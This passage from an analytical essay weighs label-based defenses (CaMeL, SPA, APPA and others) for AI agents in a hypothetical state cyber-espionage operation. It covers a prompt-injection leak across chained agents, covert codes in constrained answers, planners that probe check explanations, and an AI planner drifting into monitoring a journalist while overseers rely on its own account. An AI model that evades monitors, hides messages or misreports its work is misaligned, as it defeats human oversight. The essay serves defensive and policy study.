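An intruder must constantly respond to what it finds, as the Equifax breach illustrated. CaMeL's planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, because it writes its program before seeing any. That requirement is reasonable for a calendar but much less so for an unfamiliar network. These designs therefore probably suit the translator and the relay agent better than an agent that explores the ministry's machines.

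### Several agents and longer memories

CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent delegates work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL. They planted a malicious instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

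The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data. The receiving planner reads the instruction but can refer to the data only by name. The interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction, and the data keep their labels when they move. Keeping the labels is more important for a compartmented unit, because if a letter lost its label at the first handover, the next agent could send it anywhere.

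An agent with a long memory creates a similar difficulty, because a secret or a planted instruction can stay in its notes for weeks. SPA stores each result with its label, shows the planner only a description of the result, and restores the label when a plan uses the result. If a unit replaced its exploit agent every week, the new planner could use last week's results without reading the clues in them, but any model that worked on the server's settings would still have to read those settings.

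SPA also labels decisions. Suppose a plan tells the relay agent to pause if the letters mention new equipment. The order to pause contains no text from the letters, but the relay agent receives it only if they mention new equipment. SPA gives each step the label of any condition it depends on, so it would reject this plan before running any of it.

### Disposable branches

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once an agent's label blocks it from sending something, reading more cannot remove the block. In APPA, an authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) can approve that exact message once without changing the agent's label. A trusted program can also remove the sensitive parts of the data, or the agent can avoid the label by having a disposable copy of itself do the reading.

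Such a copy, called a branch, starts with its parent's context and label. It reads the sensitive material, returns an answer and disappears. The parent sets the format of the answer beforehand and may allow a yes or no, a number within fixed limits or a choice from a list, but not free text.

The ministry planner could have a branch read the technician's letter and limit the branch to three answers: no change, a software update or a new server. If the branch chose "new server", the planner would learn what it needed without seeing the letter. The planner's label would stay the same only if the unit had decided in advance that such an answer was allowed to leave the compartment. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that a fixed format does not make an answer true or harmless.

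APPA also checks the label that an action would produce, not only the agent's label beforehand. This matters when a single tool call opens a confidential file and sends it to somebody. The agent may have an empty label before the call, so checking only that label would let the tool send the file.

### What the protection costs

The table shows test results with and without each system's protection. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows cannot be compared with one another.

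| System | Attacks that succeeded, without and with protection | Tasks completed, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer with protection |
| multi-CaMeL | 12.9% and 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points fewer with protection |
| SPA, single requests | 0.4% and 0.0% | 53.0% and 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 0.3% and 0.2% | 62.5% and 35.3% |
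| APPA, corporate tasks | 30.0–39.5% and 0% | 90.0–92.5% and 88–90% |

The test of SPA compared its fixed plans alone with the same plans under label rules. The fixed plans alone stopped almost every attack, so the rules added little protection that this test could detect, but they caused a large loss. Most of the rejected plans broke a rule about trust rather than secrecy, because they used outside information to decide an important action. An intrusion consists largely of such decisions, since most of what the agents know about the ministry's network comes from the ministry, so a unit that adopted SPA's trust rules unchanged could do very little.

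CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, by only 13.4 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by less than one point more. Better models may therefore lose less performance under these restrictions. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the attacks were too weak to show what CaMeL adds for such a model. More importantly for compartments, Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all rules about who may read what, so their figures cover planted instructions but not secrecy.

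With its policies enforced, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that SPA's researchers also used. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a simple planner when using GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when using o1. Hiding data thus allowed some tasks that the labels would otherwise have blocked. When Fides's researchers switched off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded even though data was still hidden.

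APPA's small loss is the most encouraging result, and it depended on having ways to resolve a refusal. With one of the models, the share of corporate tasks completed fell to 56.5 percent without branches and to 35.0 percent when APPA no longer suggested how to clear a block. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two versions of Fides on these tasks, and between 26 and 35 percent of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that their policies for Fides left out several of the test's requirements. The attack figures are therefore weak evidence about Fides in general, but they illustrate how much any of these systems depends on whoever writes the policy.

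### Where labels stop helping

Labels apply to a model's context as a whole. To slow label creep, some researchers have tried to pass on only the labels of the inputs that influenced an answer. This requires estimating which inputs influenced the model, and if the estimate is wrong, a secret can lose its label. Labels also don't cover what a model learned in training.

Information-flow control also depends on accurate labels and reliable records of where data came from, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Files copied from the ministry arrive without labels, so someone has to add them. The unit can put all the files in the compartment for collected data, but a letter may contain a password that belongs with the credentials. APPA lets unlabelled data circulate until a rule requires a label. A registered program then assigns one, or APPA blocks the action.

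Declassification requires judgement, and the person or model making it may become the weak point. Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of confirming many actions. Someone who has approved ninety harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Using a model instead brings back the errors that the labels were meant to avoid. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), cited by Zhou and Zhang, describes a system that uses the policies and labels to guide the agent's planning so that it needs fewer approvals. The same information would also help an agent that was looking for a way around the rules.

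Labels do not prevent aggregation either. If the sector, the language and the mail software each have no compartment label, their combination will have none, unless the unit has foreseen the danger and added a rule for it.

### When the agent itself is the suspect

Most of these systems protect an honest agent from hostile text. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile outside input prompts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without any such input. Kravchenko and colleagues do not trust the model to follow policy, but their guarantees do not cover covert channels.

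Secrecy labels still work fairly well when the agent itself is suspect, because the software blocks a message from the exploit agent to the translator whatever the sender's reason. Defenses against planted instructions work poorly in that case. CaMeL keeps letters containing such instructions away from the planner, but it trusts the program the planner writes. If the planner itself is the danger, the unit has protected the component it needed to guard against, although the interpreter would still enforce rules about who may read what.

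Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system that tracks data through several agents and can therefore block harmful combinations. They describe the same danger on phones, where an app that can read mail credentials passes them to another that has internet access. Neither app could send the credentials out alone. A rule covering the whole path from the exploit to the relays would address the corresponding danger in the ministry operation, provided the agents used only paths the software could monitor.

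Feedback also becomes riskier, because a dishonest planner could use CaMeLoT's explanation of a failed check to learn what the checks miss instead of to repair its program. When a check fails, SPA ends the request and gives its planner no explanation. Girrens and Wang chose this so that a planner could not keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. A unit that distrusts its planner should probably do the same and have a person look at the rejected plans, even though this would slow the operation.

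A suspect branch could also use its permitted answers as a code. Seven answers with three choices each can form 3⁷ = 2,187 messages, enough to identify one of 1,024 organisations. The unit should therefore limit the number of branches as well as the format of their answers. SPA's descriptions of stored results carry a similar risk, because one planner writes them and later planners read them, so they could be used to pass messages unless the unit restricts their wording.

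Labels would have hindered the real message board only if someone had recognised that agents could use the package service to write to one another. A system configured to treat the service only as a source of software would not have checked those messages.

Cyber agents are also unusually well equipped to attack the software that enforces the labels, so the unit should run the interpreter and keep the policies on a separate machine that the agents can reach only through a narrow interface. On the ministry's own server, however, an agent working without contact, as ECHOTRIBBLE's are meant to, finds files with no labels and can write wherever its access allows. The unit can restrict what the agent carries in and check what it sends back, but it cannot enforce the writing rule on somebody else's computer.

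## Who sees the whole operation

A person or system has to assign the tasks, approve the exceptions and combine the agents' results, and this work gives it access to most of the information that the compartments separate. Premise 5 is that this person or system deserves more trust than the agents do. The unit could give the job to an officer, another AI agent or ordinary software that follows a fixed plan.

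### Three possible planners

| Planner | Speed | Response to surprises | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officer | Slow, because the agents wait for decisions | Good, if the officer has time to read the reports | The officer may be an insider |
| AI agent | Fast | Good | One agent has access to everything |
| Fixed plan | Fast | Poor | The plan may be wrong, or somebody may steal it |

The unit can vet an officer and a court can punish one, but the case of Williams, who ran Trenchant, shows that this is not always enough. Workload is likely to be the more common problem. Suppose each of the five agents in the ministry operation proposes one action a minute that needs approval, and the officer takes two minutes to review each one. The agents produce 300 requests an hour, and the officer can answer 30. To keep up, the unit needs ten officers. Each has to know the whole operation to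 judge requests properly, so speeding up the human planner's work this way expands the access list from one person to ten.

The officer could check only some of the requests. Dotterrer and colleagues want people to act as "mission orchestrators" who direct the agents, but they leave open how often a person should step in. Verifying every action would lose the speed the unit wanted from agents, but errors build up unnoticed if checks are too rare. Longer reports from the agents may not help, since their article cites research in which too much explanation overloaded the operators.

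An AI planner can read every report as it arrives. It could connect the technician's letter about new equipment with the password that stopped working, a link that a busy officer might miss. But if the planner runs on the same model as the workers, the unit has no reason to trust it more than them, and premise 5 fails. A different, more thoroughly tested model would be better. The unit could also make messaging the workers the planner's only tool, so that it cannot attack anything itself. The planner could still get the workers to carry out an attack by giving each of them a harmless-looking part of it, much as GTG-1002's operators did with Claude.

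Dotterrer and colleagues recommend Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take consequential actions all at once. An AI planner for the ministry operation would have all three, because it would hold the secrets, read reports based on the ministry's letters, and direct the intrusion. A planner that handled data without reading it would avoid some of the exposure to untrusted content, but it would adapt less well.

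Bribery and persuasion do not work on a fixed plan, and the unit's lawyers can read it before the operation starts. The people who write it still know the whole operation, as does anyone who steals the file. But the plan covers only what its writers foresaw. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which automated systems found, repaired and exploited software flaws without human help. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, the systems worked well within the contest's set file formats and types of flaw, but their methods did not carry over to varied software and unfamiliar networks. A fixed plan for the ministry's mail server would fail in much the same way once the ministry replaced the server.

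The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US Department of Defense's doctrine on cyberspace operations, accepts preauthorised actions that software carries out automatically when certain conditions arise, but it discusses them for the defence of the department's own networks. For operations in foreign networks, it calls for careful control of effects, detailed planning and national-level deconfliction. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* reports that a December 2022 revision is open only to holders of a department access card, so the current rules may differ.

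For the ministry operation, the best choice is probably an officer combined with a fixed plan that handles the routine steps and pauses for the officer's decision whenever something unexpected happens. An espionage operation that lasts for months can usually wait until morning for that decision.

### Why war favours the AI planner

Wartime attacks must often happen quickly. If the enemy's agents find and close a way in within minutes, an officer who answers after an hour is too late. A fixed plan is fast enough, but it will not fit the enemy's networks once they change during the fighting. Only the AI planner is both fast and adaptable. Each exchange with a human operator may also help the victim trace the attack, which is another reason to let agents decide on the spot.

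Dotterrer and colleagues describe the same pressure more generally. They argue that when adversaries adopt agents, defenders feel pushed to deploy their own before solving the known problems, because waiting gives up the initiative. They also argue, in favour of the AI planner, that agents may make fewer of the legal mistakes that people make under stress. This may be true when the alternative is a tired officer choosing between targets at night, but making fewer legal mistakes does not mean the planner will keep secrets or stay within its orders.

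Compartments would probably weaken early in a war. JP 3-12 warns that the pace of operations and commanders' demand for information can push users into poor security practices. It adds that urgent orders to share information have sometimes led network managers to build improvised links without adequate controls. A unit whose AI planner kept running into blocked messages would be tempted to give it access to everything and correct the labels later. The unit would do better to decide in peacetime which material an AI planner may never have, and to accept that some attacks will then be slower.

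### When secret operations collide

Someone who sees the whole of one operation may still not know about the others, so services need deconfliction. JP 3-12 divides it into a technical question and a question of risk. Engineers can settle the technical question by testing whether two tools can run on the same machine without disturbing each other. Even if they can, the effect of one may draw the adversary's attention to the machine and expose the other. Somebody has to know about both operations to judge that risk.

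The doctrine gives that role to the commander of Cyber Command, who is the Defense Department's focal point for checking offensive missions with other agencies. Regional commands are supposed to submit their plans as early as possible. The commander's view still has gaps, because special technical operations have their own planners, and anyone who needs to check against those operations has to go to them. The doctrine also warns that coordinating with other agencies often takes longer than coordinating within the department.

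The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of operations. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines and each operation works on 20 of them, chosen at random. Any two operations have about a one-in-three chance of sharing at least one machine. Five operations make ten pairs, and the chance that at least one pair overlaps is about 98 percent. Real operations probably overlap more often, because they tend to target the same few valuable machines. If agents make operations cheaper, services will presumably run more of them.

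Operation Glowing Symphony is the best-documented example of how hard these checks can be, even among people. Cyber Command launched it in November 2016 against the online propaganda of the Islamic State group (ISIS). The National Security Archive's *USCYBERCOM After Action Assessments Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2020) presents internal documents in which the command described the operation as its most complex offensive operation to date. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) traces the orders behind it, which required the task force to deconflict with Central Command, Special Operations Command and an intelligence body whose name is redacted. Some of the infrastructure ISIS used was in other countries, including American allies.

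CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command’s growing pains* quotes a briefer who wrote that the deconfliction processes "were too immature to execute". Another briefing called the vetting of targets "lengthy and difficult". At least one agency formally objected to the operation's scope or necessity, according to The Wall Street Journal. Senior officials eventually resolved the dispute, but the operation could not go ahead as the command had first planned.

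Secrecy between agencies may have caused some of this delay, but the public documents do not show how much because they leave out the substance of the objections. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, later complained that intelligence agencies tended to delay or oppose Cyber Command's attacks, arguing that they would hinder intelligence collection. That is partly an honest disagreement about whether to destroy a server or keep monitoring it. But an objection can also reveal a secret, as an order to avoid a particular server does.

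A command can deconflict an operation while revealing very little about it. In December 2016 Cyber Command sent a message to the intelligence agencies and other parts of the Defense Department. As Martelle describes it, the message announced that the operation existed and otherwise mostly listed people to contact. A team that suspected a conflict would know whom to call without learning what the operation was doing. This works if the team notices the conflict and has time to call.

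Agents would leave planners much less time to notice a conflict. The task force had to send Cyber Command a routine update every six hours, with exceptions for events such as an internal disagreement or a call from elsewhere in the military to stop. Five agents that each took one action a minute would take 1,800 actions between updates. If an ally's agent were also on the ministry's mail server, one agent could mistake the other for a hostile intruder and remove its tools before either planner knew the two had met. A brief that tells agents to stop when they find another intruder would prevent this if both sides used one.

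The unit could have software make the comparison. Each operation would register the machines it planned to touch, and a program would return only "proceed" or "wait". That is fast enough for agents, but the program would hold the targets of every operation, which is more than any single planner knows. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection avoids this by letting two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. A match still reveals that somebody else is on the machine, and a dishonest party could submit every address in the network, as an agent could with the scope service. Comparing addresses also would not show whether one tool will draw attention to another on a neighbouring machine, so a person would still have to review the difficult cases.

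After Glowing Symphony, the government sought to make cyber operations faster. CyberScoop reports that in 2018 the Trump administration replaced the rules for approving cyberattacks with a process that officials called much quicker. Cyber Command had also proposed passing some targets, which it normally keeps to itself, to coalition partners, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020) quotes General Paul Nakasone, the task force's first commander, who used a similar team against Russian activity because he valued being able to bring different elements of a team together quickly. These were sensible responses to delay, but each means fewer checks or more sharing, and an agent-run operation would create stronger pressure for both.

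### What supervisors stop seeing

Compartments also hide an operation from the people who are supposed to restrain it. Suppose each compartment of the ministry operation has its own supervisor, and the following steps take place over a month.

| Step | What its supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| The network agent lists the people who write most often to the ministry's press office | Research on the target |
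| The translator receives a numbered list of senders whose letters it should translate first | A change of priorities |
| The credentials agent keeps its access open for two more months | A routine extension |
| The planner sends its readers a monthly summary of the letters from sender 7 | A report on one of the ministry's contacts |

Sender 7 is a journalist in the unit's own country, and the unit has no authority to monitor her. Every step takes place on a permitted server, so the operation passes a scope check. Only someone who knows who sender 7 is and can also see the monthly summaries could recognise what the unit is doing. An AI planner ordered to find out what the press knows about the ministry might produce this plan without anyone having intended to monitor her.

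A lawyer usually approves an operation from the unit's own description of it, and a legislative committee may see only a summary of many operations. The planner is the obvious author of both because nobody else knows enough to write them. If the planner is an AI agent, the lawyers and legislators checking on it will depend on its own account of what it did.

The CIA had a similar problem with people before the Vault 7 loss, when it failed to act in a coordinated way on the warning signs about Schulte. With agents, the signs may be smaller and come much faster.

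### Reviewers who can read but not act

One answer is a small review body, outside the unit, that could read the records of every compartment but would have no power to instruct an agent, change a file or connect to a target. If it found something like the monitoring of sender 7, it would tell an official who could stop the operation. The reviewers would have no means of misusing the exploit or destroying the ministry's mail.

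The review body has access to all five compartments and could still leak them. In the earlier calculation, five agents with one compartment each had an expected loss of 1 percent of the secrets. If the review body has a 1 percent chance of leaking the whole record, the expected loss doubles to 2 percent. The chance of losing everything returns to 1 percent, the same as for one agent with no compartments.

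If the unit can lower the reviewers' risk to 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 1.1 percent and the chance of losing everything is 1 in 1,000. But a body that reviews twenty operations could lose all twenty in one theft, so a foreign service would put far more effort into stealing from it than into subverting a translator. DevLAN's backups were such a target.

The best way to reduce the danger is to limit what the reviewers can see. They need to know which agent did what, to which machine, on whose instruction and when. They rarely need the exploit's code, and they don't need most of the letters until something looks wrong. The unit could require two people to be present to open the most sensitive files. JP 3-12 recommends such two-person controls to guard against insiders.

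The volume of records is harder to deal with. Five agents that each take one action a minute produce 7,200 entries a day. Even in Glowing Symphony, which people ran, Cyber Command could not handle the terabytes of data it had planned to collect. A review body will therefore probably want an AI agent to read the records first, and that agent will see the whole operation too.

An AI reviewer is still safer than an AI planner. It needs no connection to the outside and no channel to the workers. The unit can run it on a different model and restrict its output to a list of entry numbers for a person to examine. Premise 5 is therefore easier to satisfy for a reviewer than for a planner, whose instructions have to reach the workers and change what they do. The reviewer might miss things, and an instruction planted in a letter might make it ignore an entry, so people should also check some entries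 at random.

### What current proposals cover

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which are AI systems that could run complex attacks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The Just Security article of August 2026, whose author works at the institute, applies similar concerns to private firms that may carry out operations for the US government. The research agenda by Dotterrer and colleagues comes from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point but is not official policy. The table compares the three documents.

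| | Institute's report | Just Security | Dotterrer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Strict limits on who can reach a model's weights and training data | No specific rule | Least privilege for the software that connects agents to tools, and the Rule of Two |
| Authorisation | Approval of high-risk attacks by a president or minister, based on a written risk assessment | Certification of each AI system by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress | A call for clearer rules, with the division of control between people and agents left to research |
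| Logging | Records that trace a system's history | Detailed logs that nobody can alter unnoticed | No specific proposal |

None of the three works proposes compartments for agents. The Rule of Two comes closest, but it concerns dangerous combinations of access and action in one agent, and an agent could satisfy it while knowing every secret in an operation. All three mainly address agents that act outside their orders or that an adversary takes over, which may be why they concentrate on permissions, testing and the ability to shut a system down. Nothing in them suggests a deliberate decision against compartments.

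Several of the proposals would work less well in a compartmented unit. Just Security proposes that the government tell congressional committees when an operation exceeds its limits, but someone has to notice first, and none of the supervisors would have noticed in the case of sender 7. The institute's report recommends formal channels and stronger protection for staff who report strange behaviour by agents, but a supervisor who can see only the translator's compartment has little to report.

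The logs, by contrast, would show too much, and neither the institute's report nor Just Security specifies who may read them. Just Security's notices to Congress are less sensitive, because they cover whether a system is fit for use and why, and need not name a target. But they would go to the committees for defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs, which is a long access list if the reasons mention what the system can do.

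The institute's report suggests a small version of the read-only reviewer: a second AI system that could accompany an agent working without contact and watch it for signs of tampering or strange behaviour. The monitor could run on separate weights, read the agent's output without being able to change it, and share no memory with it. Unlike a read-only reviewer, it could also shut the agent down. According to the report, these choices guarantee nothing, and the arrangement is weaker than having a person make the final check. For ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, which are supposed to report back as little as possible, such a monitor may be the only supervision available during the operation.

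Rules on compartments would fit easily into the written risk assessment that the institute wants before a high-risk attack. The assessment could list what each agent may read and name every person and system that can read everything, including the reviewers and whoever keeps the logs. The official who signs it would then know how many places could leak the whole operation.
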